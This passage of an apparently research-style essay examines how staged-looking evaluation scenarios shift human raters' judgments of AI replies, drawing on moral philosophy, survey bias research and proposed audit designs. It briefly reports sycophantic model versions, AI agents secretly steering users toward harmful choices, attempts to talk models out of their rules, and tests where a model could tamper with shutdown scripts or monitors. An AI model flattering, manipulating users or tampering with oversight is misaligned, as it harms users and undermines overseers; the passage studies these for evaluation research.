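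When the models answered the questions alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used them, the gap shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. When it didn't, the reason was often that the person had asked a related but vaguer question. The participants had the full question in front of them, so they knew more than they told the model, just as Bean's participants did.

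Chang and colleagues tried to replace a user's natural interest in the answer with money. Participants got $5 for finishing and another 10 cents for each right answer, up to $1.30. In two pilot studies, one with the bonus and one without, people with the bonus were about 3 percentage points more accurate and had slightly longer conversations. With 60 people in one pilot and 100 in the other, a difference that small could easily be chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about real users, because the bonus was very small and some users, such as a student who will fail a course if she doesn't understand the problem, have far more at stake.

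The researchers acknowledge that they had to assign questions to participants, and that people might behave differently with a question they cared about. Participants also answered 13 questions in a row, which few users would do. In early pilots, the college mathematics questions were too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. Someone who chose to study college mathematics could probably have questioned it.

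Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and almost half of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In 7, the researchers simulated the AI system. This lets researchers decide exactly when the advice will be wrong, but it may not reproduce the mistakes that a real system makes.

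Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to accept an AI system's bad advice when a right answer matters more to them, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email. Stand-ins with little at stake may therefore accept bad advice that a real user would have checked, and they have no reason to mark it down if they haven't noticed it is bad.

Bean and Chang measured what people did with a chatbot, and most of the experiments in the review measured whether people followed advice. Neither is the same as rating an answer. The results apply mainly when developers ask raters to write the requests as well as judge the replies, because a rater who asks a different question from a real user will also get a different answer to rate.

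Some datasets have no real users whose judgments could be compared with the raters'. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to invent most of the 800 conversations in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, including one between a gym owner and a client choosing a trainer. Five annotators then judged whether each AI-written continuation made sense. They can reasonably judge whether a reply fits the conversation, but no one can check whether it would have helped the client.

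### Users who like the wrong answer

Being closer to the problem doesn't always make a user a better judge than someone standing in for her. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random. Users tended to praise the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, and some praised it to encourage it to go further. Such a user knows whether she got what she wanted, but if the answer helps her harass a neighbour, an outsider can take the neighbour's interests into account.

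Users can also like answers that are bad for them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to judge claims on their merits, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most flattering version 9%.

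About 400 people then each used one of the versions, half to discuss policies such as a four-day working week and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the flattering versions above the one without instructions.

The participants gave their own opinions about the working week, but they were role-playing in the email tasks, which involved complaints about headphones they hadn't bought and neighbours they didn't have. Someone who really wanted a refund might have been more grateful for blunt criticism of a draft. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so the experiment doesn't show that the more popular versions did any harm. The accuracy figures come from the separate benchmark, not from the conversations that people rated.

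Other experiments that Naveed and Fain cite come closer to showing harm. In one on personal conflicts, flattering AI made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another, on a technical task, it could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. A user in either situation might rate the chatbot highly because she doesn't know it has left her worse off.

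An outsider can correct such a rating only if she knows the subject and the transcript contains the relevant facts. In Bean's experiment, two people playing the student with the headache told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and pain from bright light. It told one to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark, quiet room. A real patient might have found the second answer reassuring and rated it highly, but a doctor reading the conversation would have recognised the danger. The same doctor might have missed the gallstones, because the participant playing that patient never said where the pain was.

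## When judgments of artificial and real cases differ, which should count?

A doctor can say which of GPT-4o's two answers about the headache was dangerous, regardless of what the patient thought. In the shed lock example, 60% of raters prefer the refusal when the request seems ordinary and 75% when it seems staged, and no similar fact shows which figure is right. A developer who treats the 75% as distorted is assuming that people judge better when a case seems real. Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar assumption, because they test their theories on invented cases and need to know how far to trust judgments about them.

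### Habits formed on ordinary cases

One reason to trust judgments of real cases is that people learned to judge in ordinary life. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, describes moral intuitions as habits formed by upbringing and experience. People can only learn fairly simple principles, such as not lying, so the principles will sometimes give the wrong answer in an unusual situation. One of Hare's examples is a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and who somehow knows that nobody will find out. Most readers recoil, and Hare is glad, because the same intuition guides them well in common cases. But he thinks their reaction shows only that they were well brought up and doesn't settle what this sheriff ought to do.

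Hare had something to gain from this conclusion, because his theory leads to the same judgments as utilitarianism, and critics of utilitarianism often use cases such as the sheriff's. But the point about habits is plausible even to someone who rejects his theory.

However, Hare's argument favours familiar cases, which are not always real ones. The students who had to choose between one mouse and five thought the choice might be real, but nobody's upbringing prepares them for cages wired to a shock machine. A rater who grades last month's refund requests is judging hypothetical but very familiar cases. If Hare is right, the rater's intuitions deserve more trust than the students'. His argument therefore counts against judgments of implausible cases, but not against judgments that merely have no consequences.

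### Answers that may not transfer

Even a correct judgment of a strange case may not apply to other cases. Dowding (2022) explains why in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, using two terms from experimental science. An invented case has internal validity if the verdict depends on the feature the author wanted to test, and external validity if the verdict also holds for other cases.

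Dowding's example is a story used by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Nearly all of Haidt's subjects called this wrong, but they gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the danger to a child. Dowding says a philosopher might take the story at face value and find nothing wrong. But nothing about real siblings would follow from that verdict, because contraception can fail, secrets come out, and people can be wrong about how they will feel. He thinks the same objection could apply to every case that stipulates certainty.

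The more fantastic a story is, the more the reader has to fill in. In an essay on abortion, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined seeds that drift through the window, take root in the carpet and grow into people. Readers who disagree about whether it is wrong to pull one up may really disagree about whether it is a person or a plant. Dowding cites Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) for the view that people can't trust their intuitions about stories this fantastic.

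Kathleen Wilkes raised a similar problem in the debate about what makes someone the same person over time. She held that a thought experiment, like a laboratory experiment, has to specify any background conditions that could affect the result. Philosophers still disagree about how much detail is enough. Wilkes and others object that stories in which surgeons move a person's cerebrum into another body seem to support a theory only because they leave so much out. Beck defends these stories against that objection in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*.

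The case of the bomb that only an insult can stop also leaves a lot out, so raters have to guess who built the bomb and how an insult could affect it. Two raters who guess differently are judging different cases. The father whose son is trapped in a shed with a leaking gas cylinder is an unlikely user too, but his story takes place in a world that raters know. A reply on AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer readers' questions, defends cases of this kind. It discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's scenario about machines that save distant children. The reply argues that even someone who thinks morality applies only to life as we know it can imagine such machines in our world and learn something about real obligations.

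Jonathan Dancy's objection in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985) would apply even to a clear and believable story. Suppose a philosopher has worked out exactly which features make an act right in an imaginary case. Dancy asks whether a real case with those features must get the same verdict, whatever else differs, and argues that it is hopeless to extract a principle from the imaginary case and apply it to the real one. On his view, as Nate Jackson describes it in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016), an imaginary case can give people "reminders" of what may matter. The father's story could remind a developer that an emergency may justify helping a stranger with a lock. It can't show how much an emergency matters when the user has also said the shed belongs to his ex-wife, who has told him to stay away.

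A developer who trains a reward model on staged cases relies on the kind of transfer Dancy doubts. A large network can learn that an emergency counts for less when the user has a grudge, but only if some of its training cases contain both. This objection applies as much to a narrow set of cases as to an invented one, since a hundred real emergencies in which nobody had a grudge would leave the same gap.

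### Why philosophers keep inventing cases

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, replies that ordinary cases can't decide between moral theories, because every credible theory gives acceptable answers to them. Reddy and colleagues used the trolley problem to make a similar point about training data. A philosopher who wants to find out which feature makes a moral difference needs two cases that differ only in that feature, and such pairs are rare in real life. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, someone pushes a man with her hands and uses his body to stop the trolley. In another version, his body still stops the trolley, but she drops him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch from a distance. If people object less to the trapdoor, the pushing must have been part of what bothered them.

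Kauppinen also argues that judging a stipulated case takes less ability than judging a real one. To decide whether a real user should get help with a shed lock, a rater has to find out who owns the shed and then decide what follows from that. If the prompt states who owns it, she can skip the first step, but only if she accepts that statement, and the experiments on disbelief suggest that many people don't.

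Kamm thinks people can overcome this problem by imagining a case thoroughly. In an interview, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (Voorhoeve, 2009), she says that she has no considered judgment about a case until she can picture it. In one of her examples, a single organ could save either a janitor or a doctor who would go on to save five people. In another, Kamm has several organs but is too weak to cross a river to the five patients who need most of them. Two more patients are on her side, and one of them would be strong enough to cross after a transplant. Kamm wouldn't favour the doctor over the janitor, but she would favour the patient who could cross the river. She concludes that a patient's usefulness can count if it helps to distribute the organs she already has.

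Voorhoeve suggests that Kamm may be following a habit. In real life, people seldom know what a patient will do later, so they learn to consider only the best use of their own resources. The habit isn't justified in a story that states exactly what the doctor will do. Kamm answers that she can picture the doctor going straight from his treatment to operate on the five, and still sees a difference between the cases. She doesn't believe that people's capacity to reason is "so limited by habitual responses".

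That may be true of someone who has spent decades on such cases, but it is weak evidence about raters. Kauppinen acknowledges that the order of the cases, the reader's mood and even the characters' names can affect people's verdicts on trolley problems. He defends philosophers mainly by arguing that they compare related cases and revise their first verdicts when others criticise them. A rater who judges one case and moves on does neither. Kamm herself warns that agreement doesn't prove a judgment correct, since everyone makes certain mistakes about probability. Most raters could likewise share a mistake.

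A better reason to use hypothetical judgments of ordinary requests is that the rater has no stake in the outcome. Hare points out that people under stress can easily "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves. Someone in trouble can persuade herself that a lie will do her a lot of good and do others very little harm. A man who wants to get into his ex-wife's shed may reason the same way because he is angry with her or wants something inside, but a rater judging his request has neither motive.

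### What a difference between two verdicts can prove

The psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to determine by experiment which moral judgments deserve trust. He argues that the killer's use of physical force is morally irrelevant, so something must be wrong when people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, accept that inference but point out that it doesn't show which judgment is wrong, because people may worry too much about pushing the man or too little about diverting the trolley.

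The shed example has the same ambiguity. If the staged look of a request shouldn't affect the answer, the rise from 60% to 75% shows that at least one figure is wrong. Raters may be too suspicious of the staged version or too trusting of the realistic one.

Another of Greene's arguments would settle the trolley question. He thinks that automatic emotional reactions produce judgments that follow moral rules, while conscious reasoning produces judgments that maximise welfare. He adds that people should rely on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, so they should place more trust in the judgments that maximise welfare. Dale and Gawronski challenge the link between reasoning and welfare-maximising judgments using the CNI model, which estimates three influences on people's answers: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

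An ordinary trolley problem can't separate respect for a norm from reluctance to act, as Körner and Deutsch noted, so researchers who use the model add dilemmas in which a norm requires action, and others in which acting would do more harm than good. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, as in the trolley problem, the model gives the probability that a person will choose to act as

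P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that C and N are both 0.3 and I is 0.5. The probability of acting in the trolley problem is then about 55%. If I rises to 0.7, the probability falls to 45%, although people care about consequences and norms as much as before. It would also fall to 45% if I stayed at 0.5 and C dropped to 0.15, meaning that people cared half as much about consequences, so the answers alone would not show which change had happened.

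When researchers distracted people with a mental task, they became more reluctant to act, but their sensitivity to consequences didn't change. This is hard to reconcile with Greene's claim that people need conscious reasoning to weigh consequences. Dale and Gawronski conclude that the evidence doesn't show that utilitarian judgments are better. They add that even if utilitarian judgments did come from conscious reasoning, and such reasoning were reliable, other judgments wouldn't necessarily be less reliable.

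The same approach could show what a judgment shift consists of. If raters refuse staged requests for help with locks more often than real ones, they may be applying a norm against assisting burglars. If they also refuse staged requests for first aid instructions more often, where a norm favours helping, they are more likely to be avoiding action in general. But this wouldn't prove them wrong, because, as Dale and Gawronski point out, a general reluctance to act can come from the moral norm "first, do no harm".

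### Thinking an act right and doing it

Some of the gap between written dilemmas and real behaviour may come from asking different questions. In some of the studies that Dale and Gawronski review, researchers asked whether an act was acceptable or whether participants would perform it. When asked about their own conduct, participants were more reluctant to act and less sensitive to moral norms. The answers differed even though both questions were about hypothetical dilemmas. The two questions differ in several ways, and Dale and Gawronski caution that personal involvement may not explain both effects.

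A person can also fail to do what she rightly thinks she should. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty. If a traveller in his position lost his nerve and told the truth, this would show that he found the lie hard to tell, not that he had been wrong to approve of it. We would need to know about the lost nerve to predict what travellers do at borders, but not to judge what they should do.

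Behaviour is better evidence of whether people believe what they say. Kamm discusses philosophers who argue that failing to give $1,000 to save a life is as bad as killing, but say they don't give the money because they are weak. She points out that no one would say this about having killed somebody for $1,000, so she doubts that they believe their own theory. On this view, a gap between judgment and behaviour counts against the judgment mainly when people aren't troubled by it. For example, a student might say it would be right to shock one mouse to spare five, but be unable to press the button. He probably meant what he said if he regrets this afterwards, but perhaps not if he feels fine about it.

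### Helpfulness, harm and rare emergencies

Whether a user will find a reply helpful depends mostly on the user, so a rater who labels it is predicting the user's judgment. If people who are really locked out of their sheds prefer the explanation, a rater who chose the refusal predicted wrongly. Kamm's and Kauppinen's arguments can't justify the rater's choice, because they defend judgments about what is right, not predictions of what someone else will want. The user's first impression isn't always the best standard either, since people may like flattery that leaves them worse off. It would be better to ask users after they have tried the advice and know whether the lock opened.

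Judgments of harm combine facts with values. One factual question is how often instructions for opening a padlock lead to a burglary, and crime records would be a better guide to that than a rater's or a user's intuition. Deciding how bad a burglary is compared with a wasted afternoon takes a value judgment. A detached rater has an advantage in making it, because the user has her own interests and the possible victim isn't in the conversation.

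A detached rater isn't necessarily impartial. Hare argues that people who make a moral judgment must be willing to accept it if they were in the position of anyone it affects. A rater who thinks about the burgled neighbour but forgets the owner locked out in the rain fails that test, just as a selfish user does. The judgment of the realistic version may therefore be fairer if the staged version makes raters think only about the victim, but less fair if the realistic version makes them sympathise only with the user.

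A developer who decides how a model should respond to rare emergencies is choosing a rule, which the model will apply to every similar message. Hare compares choosing a moral rule to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and increase it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one. He recommends weighing how good or bad a rule's results would be in each kind of case against how often such cases occur. A rare case can still justify a rule if the stakes are high enough. For example, a rule that does 1 unit of harm in each of 10,000 ordinary conversations is worth having if it prevents 50,000 units of harm in one other.

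For the father's request, suppose again that explaining how to open the lock does 4 units of good if his story is true and 1 unit of harm if a burglar made it up. The model should then help if more than one in five such messages are true. That share might fall if burglars learned that the story worked.

Neither a real father's judgment nor a rater's verdict on the stipulated case can settle which rule is better. The father knows that his son is in the shed and has little reason to think about burglars who tell the same story, and in the rater's case the story is always true. But the developer needs the rater's verdict to estimate how much good the explanation does when the story is true. That verdict is a hypothetical judgment that depends on the rater accepting the stipulation.

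If she privately doubts the story, the developer may count the chance of a lie twice. Suppose she thinks it is 50% likely to be true and so values the explanation at 1.5 units (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1) instead of 4. The developer takes 1.5 as the value of helping a real father and combines it with records showing that 30% of such messages are true. The expected value of explaining then seems to be 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.25, so the model refuses. With the correct figure of 4, the expected value would have been 0.5, and the model would have told the father how to open the lock.

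## How can a feedback or evaluation design detect and reduce the effect?

A developer can correct for a rater's doubts about whether a scenario is real only if it knows how much those doubts changed her answer. There is no published test of this effect, so the developer would have to run one on its own raters.

### A matched-pair audit

The test compares ordinary requests with staged-looking copies of them:

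1. Collect requests that real users sent, with two replies to each.
2. Write a staged version of each request that keeps every fact relevant to the choice. The one about the shed might begin "Scenario 14. User X has lost the key to a garden shed and asks an AI system how to open the lock."
3. Write an ordinary-sounding paraphrase too, which changes about as many words.
4. Assign versions to raters at random, keep the replies the same, and never show a rater two versions of one request.
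5. After the last case, ask raters how believable the cases were and what they thought the task was for.

The design includes a paraphrase because rewording alone can change the ratings, as it did for the two reactor prompts. The believability questions come last because answering them about one case will make raters suspicious of the next one.

The number of ratings depends mostly on the size of the shift. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

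n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

ratings. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 60% of raters prefer the refusal in the ordinary version and 65% in the staged one, n is 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470. A shift to 75%, as in the earlier example, would take only about 150.

The formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person. Some people are stricter than others, so a second rating from the same person adds less information than one from somebody new. If each rater judges m cases and her ratings have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many ratings. With 20 cases per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs nearly 2,900 ratings per version. Showing each rater a mixture of staged and ordinary cases avoids most of this increase, because a strict rater then raises the share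 of refusals in both. But raters may guess from the contrast what the audit is about.

The effect of staging also varies between requests, so thousands of ratings of one request would show only how staging affected that request. Suppose the shift averages 5 percentage points but varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10. To detect the average shift, the developer would need at least 32 requests, even with unlimited raters. With 100 requests, it would need about 2,140 ratings per version, or about 21 for each version of each request. If a rating takes a minute and raters earn $15 an hour, all three versions would cost about $1,600. Opposite shifts on different topics cancel in the average, so a developer might want a separate result for each topic, which would cost about $1,600 per topic.

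Asking some raters to be strict and others to be lenient would also bound how much of the shift comes from raters' wish to please. But no version of the audit described so far has real consequences, so it can't measure how the lack of them affects ratings. For harmless requests, a developer could send waiting users the reply that raters choose, and tell only half of the raters beforehand that this will happen.

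### Raters who didn't believe the case

Dropping raters who say afterwards that they found the staged version unbelievable can seriously bias the results. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this common practice can cause bias because the treatment itself can affect who fails the check.

Suppose that 60% of raters are trusting and 40% are suspicious. In both the ordinary and staged versions of the shed question, 40% of the trusting raters and 90% of the suspicious ones prefer the refusal, so 60% of all raters prefer it. Staging therefore has no effect on anyone's judgment. All the raters believe the ordinary version, but the suspicious ones say they didn't believe the staged one. If the developer drops those raters from the staged version, only the trusting ones remain, and the share who prefer the refusal falls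 to 40%. The developer would wrongly conclude that staging makes people 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the refusal.

Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in the analysis and estimating a range for the effect among people who would pass the check. If anyone who believes the staged version would also have believed the ordinary one, the believers in this example correspond to some unknown 60% of the other group. Between a third and all of that 60% preferred the refusal, so the shift among believers is between −60 and +7 points. The range includes the true value of zero but is too wide to be much use. It would be narrower if fewer people disbelieved the case.

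Answers shaped by doubt can also be informative. In surveys about public projects, some people say they would pay little or nothing because they don't trust the authorities to deliver. Researchers usually classify these answers as protests, then drop or adjust them. Sun argues in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that such people are answering rationally, since the project they are asked to pay for may never be delivered.

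The same reasoning could correct some ratings. The rater who half believed the father's story valued the explanation at 1.5 units instead of 4. If the developer asks her how likely she thinks the story is, it can work backwards to the 4 units: (1.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 4. The result is only as accurate as her estimate of her own doubt, and the calculation needs a value, while most raters give only a choice. A cruder method, which doesn't require dropping any raters, is to have other people score how believable each case is and check whether the shift is larger for cases with low scores.

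### Starting from real requests

The most obvious remedy is to use fewer invented cases, but real ones often contain things users wouldn't want a stranger to read. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had a model write all the requests for personal advice in their dataset, and note that publishing it therefore can't leak anyone's private information. A developer could instead delete names and addresses from real messages, but a message full of blanks starts to look like a test, and the deleted details may be the ones a rater needs.

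Invented cases can protect the raters too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed scripted problems, such as choosing a weight-loss medication, with AI agents, some of which secretly steered them towards a harmful option. Doing this with people's own medical decisions would have been hard to justify. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment.

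*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 56 tests of ways economists have tried to make hypothetical choices more realistic. One way is to start from something the respondent has really done and change a few details, such as making her usual journey to work slower or more expensive. In a study by Chiu and Guevara, ordinary survey questions underestimated how much commuters would pay to save time, but questions built around their real journeys gave values statistically indistinguishable from those in their actual choices. Haghani and colleagues found very few other tests of this method.

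A rater could similarly take a question she once asked a chatbot, change one fact and compare replies to the new version. She would know the background, and nobody else's privacy would be at risk. However, this method won't produce many questions about emergencies such as gas leaks.

Real data can also correct answers to invented cases. According to Haghani and colleagues, earlier research found that hypothetical choices often give roughly the right trade-offs between features but the wrong market shares, so researchers fit one model to both hypothetical and real choices. A developer could similarly use constructed cases to learn how much a claim of ownership or an emergency matters, and reports from real users to set the overall refusal rate. The developer would have to do this separately for each topic, because the errors in hypothetical choices vary in direction.

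### Screening for believable cases

Most recent evaluations keep their invented cases and check whether people find them realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios that test whether models behave well under pressure. In one, a user claims start-up experience to make the model withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan. Human reviewers checked the machine-generated scenarios, and then 100 people from Prolific rated the realism of a sample of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters for each.

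Plausibility, meaning how likely the situation was to occur in real use, averaged 3.86. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, such as attempts to talk a model out of its rules, which score lower but which a safety benchmark needs. Their "overall realism" score is higher, at 4.10, because it also averages in clarity, relevance and whether the scenario tests what it should. A far-fetched scenario can score well on all three. The footbridge dilemma, for example, is clear. Plausibility and naturalness alone average about 3.9.

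A score of 3.86 would be easier to interpret if the same people had also rated real conversations. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that simulates users, four annotators read 300 conversations with an education chatbot and labeled each user as human, bot or impossible to tell. Real customers were the users in 75 of them, so the researchers could see how often people mistake a real user for a bot. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) matches real and simulated text more closely. Experts saw the background to a legal case, an attorney's next four questions and two unlabeled sets of answers in random order, one from the real witness and one from a model. A developer could adapt this for a matched-pair audit by also asking the experts to judge the witness.

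Who does the checking also matters. In *SimXAI* (2026), five members of the researchers' own group rated generated conversations 3.75 out of 5 on average. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 generated scenarios for testing AI agent safety and agreed on whether to pass 147 of them. They also checked whether each scenario had the right risk label, so they knew it was a test. An ordinary rater who sees the scenario without a label may find it more believable, or less believable if they have never considered that such a thing could happen.

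Checks that name a specific fault help the writer fix a message more than a score does. The annotators for *TurnFlow* (2026) flagged 4.1% of simulated users' messages as too complete, 2.5% as too polite and 5.8% as following a template. *PersonaFactory* (2026) separates two easily confused questions, whether a person or a model wrote a message and whether a real speaker might plausibly write it. A message from the shop customer whose house was struck twice by lightning would score well on only one of them.

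Small panels are better at describing a whole benchmark than at picking out bad cases. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of five raters' scores has a standard error of 0.45. A scenario that would score 3.8 with unlimited raters then has about a one in four chance of falling below a cut-off of 3.5. More fundamentally, none of these checks tests whether people judge the less realistic cases differently. A developer could test this by adding the believability scores to the audit, and might find that a case with a score of 3 doesn't shift people's judgments.

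### Can a model do the screening?

AI models can score thousands of cases cheaply, but the scores depend on how the developer asks for them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Menon compared ten generated tests with ten real conversations from WildChat. In the tests, one model played a developer and another could tamper with a shutdown script or a monitoring system. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged the tests and conversations. Sometimes they picked the more realistic of a test and a real conversation shown together, and sometimes they scored each separately from 0 to 10.

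| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often a test won when it came second in the pair | 30 to 43 points | 7 to 9 points |
| How often a test won, with the order balanced | 28% to 45% | 4.4% to 7% |
| How often a test would have won, going by the separate scores | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet said one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but "reflects a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Balancing the order removes this bias from the average, but not the disagreement between separate scoring and direct comparison. Some of that disagreement may arise because Menon averaged three separate scores for each transcript before comparing them, which reduces random variation, while a single comparison keeps it. If a test averaged 4 and a real conversation averaged 5, comparing the averages would always rank the real conversation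 higher, but the test could still win a fair number of single comparisons.

Neither method has been shown to predict what human raters believe, because Menon didn't compare the judges with people. Menon wanted to learn whether models recognise tests, and a model may do so from signs a person would overlook, or miss an absurdity a person would notice. The judges also knew that one transcript in each pair was synthetic, whereas raters usually get no such hint. A developer could have people score a few hundred cases separately and check which of the model's scores is closer to theirs. Separate scores seem more likely to match, since raters also see a scenario without a real one beside it, but that is a guess.

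### Context, stipulations and "cannot judge"

Supplying missing context is often easier than making a scenario realistic, but it is hard to decide who should get that context. If a rater learns that the man owns the shed but the model wasn't told this, she may mark down a refusal that was sensible given the information the model had. The developer should therefore either put the fact in the request, so that both have it, or tell the rater what information the model had. The developer should also leave out decorative detail, which can distract her from the facts that matter.

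A one-sentence instruction can tell raters which facts to accept, but people only partly follow it. A developer could instead split the question into three parts. For the father's request, it would ask raters which reply is better if the boy is in the shed, which is better if he isn't, and how likely the story is. It could then replace the third answer with its own records of how often such stories turn out to be true. This prevents the double counting that made the model refuse in the earlier example. However, it triples the number of questions, and raters who find the story ridiculous may still struggle to answer the question that assumes it is true.

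A rater who can't make sense of a case needs a way to say so. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people pick the better of two courses of action for each scenario, but also let them answer "about the same" or mark the case as not applicable if it contained no real choice. The raters chose "about the same" 7% of the time and almost never chose "not applicable".

Raters rarely needed it, partly because three other people had already checked every scenario, and a single objection removed a scenario from the set. That cut the set from 2,480 to 2,262. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios with the wrong descriptions attached. The checkers rejected 87% of these, and the rest happened to make sense. So people can reliably spot a scenario that doesn't make sense, but this test didn't measure whether they would admit to not believing one.

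The way the developer counts "cannot judge" answers also affects the result. Suppose 60 raters prefer the refusal, 25 prefer the explanation and 15 can't judge. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted an undecided answer as half a vote for each side, which would give the refusal 67.5%. Leaving the 15 out would give it 70.6%, and would cause the same problem as dropping people who disbelieve the case. A separate label preserves the information that the case confused people. Raters paid by the case should earn as much for "cannot judge" as for an answer, or they will guess. Some will then use it to get through hard cases faster, so the developer has to check for people who choose it far more often than others.

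### What to pay raters for

Bonuses are common in research on how people use AI advice. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 such studies with paid online participants and found that 47 described both a base payment and a bonus. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the amounts. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as the participant's main motive. For example, a participant playing a judge in a bail decision may care mostly about earning two dollars.

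A bonus for accuracy makes sense when there is a right answer, but most feedback has none, and a bonus for agreement would reward guessing. A developer could instead pay raters based on what happens to the user. For example, raters could predict which reply will get a user's shed open and earn more if the user later reports that it did. This ties the rater's interests to the user's, but the developer has to wait for reports that many users will never send. It also rewards only helpfulness, since a burglar who got into the shed would report success too.

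The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum is a scoring method that rewards honest answers when nobody knows the right one. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Suppose raters predict that 20% will prefer the explanation to the refusal, but 30% do. Those who chose the explanation each get ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while those who chose the refusal get ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, even when it is a minority view.

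Haghani and colleagues describe a study in which the method narrowed, but did not close, the gap between survey answers and real purchases in a grocery shop. With raters, the method can only reduce the effect of wanting to please. A rater who honestly judges the staged version more strictly will earn the bonus for saying so, and her ratings will still differ between the two versions.

### Scripts against hypothetical bias

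Economists most often try to reduce hypothetical bias by adding a few sentences to the survey. In "cheap talk", they tell respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, explain why, and ask them to answer as if the purchase were real. In a consequentiality script, they tell respondents that their answers matter, for example because the government may use the results. In a certainty follow-up, they ask respondents how sure they are of each answer.

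*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that all three helped. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) gives the size of each effect. The last column applies each effect to an item that people actually pay $10 for but would otherwise say they'd pay $20 for, which is about the average overstatement.

| Method | Reduction in the gap | Stated price |
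|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $20.00 |
| Cheap talk | 41% | $15.90 |
| Consequentiality script | 95% | $10.50 |
| Certainty follow-up | 99% | $10.10 |

In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) later combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20%. This fits the table, where $15.90 is 20.5% less than $20. They also found that cheap talk works better where the bias is larger.

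Individual studies are much less consistent. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga) found twelve studies that had tested cheap talk and published the script. Three found it effective and four had mixed results. The scripts also differ a great deal. Of the 172 the paper examined, only 10% described the bias, explained it and discussed its implications, as the original script did.

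A cheap talk script can lower the prices people say they would pay without making those prices more realistic. About half of the tests that Haghani and colleagues reviewed had no real purchases to compare with, so they could show only that a script changed the answers. If researchers tell people that most respondents overstate what they would pay, people may give lower figures just to oblige. Bosworth and Taylor (2012) compared cheap talk with real payments, looking separately at whether people bought anything and which product they chose. The script and real payments had different effects on both decisions.

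A serious problem with using cheap talk on raters is that a developer doesn't know whether its raters are too strict or too lenient, whereas economists usually know the direction of the bias they warn people about. A warning that people judge invented cases too strictly would probably make raters more lenient whether or not it was true. The certainty follow-up has a similar weakness. Economists sometimes use it to count an unsure "yes" as a "no", which lowers the total, but when a rater is unsure which of two replies is better, there is no obvious default.

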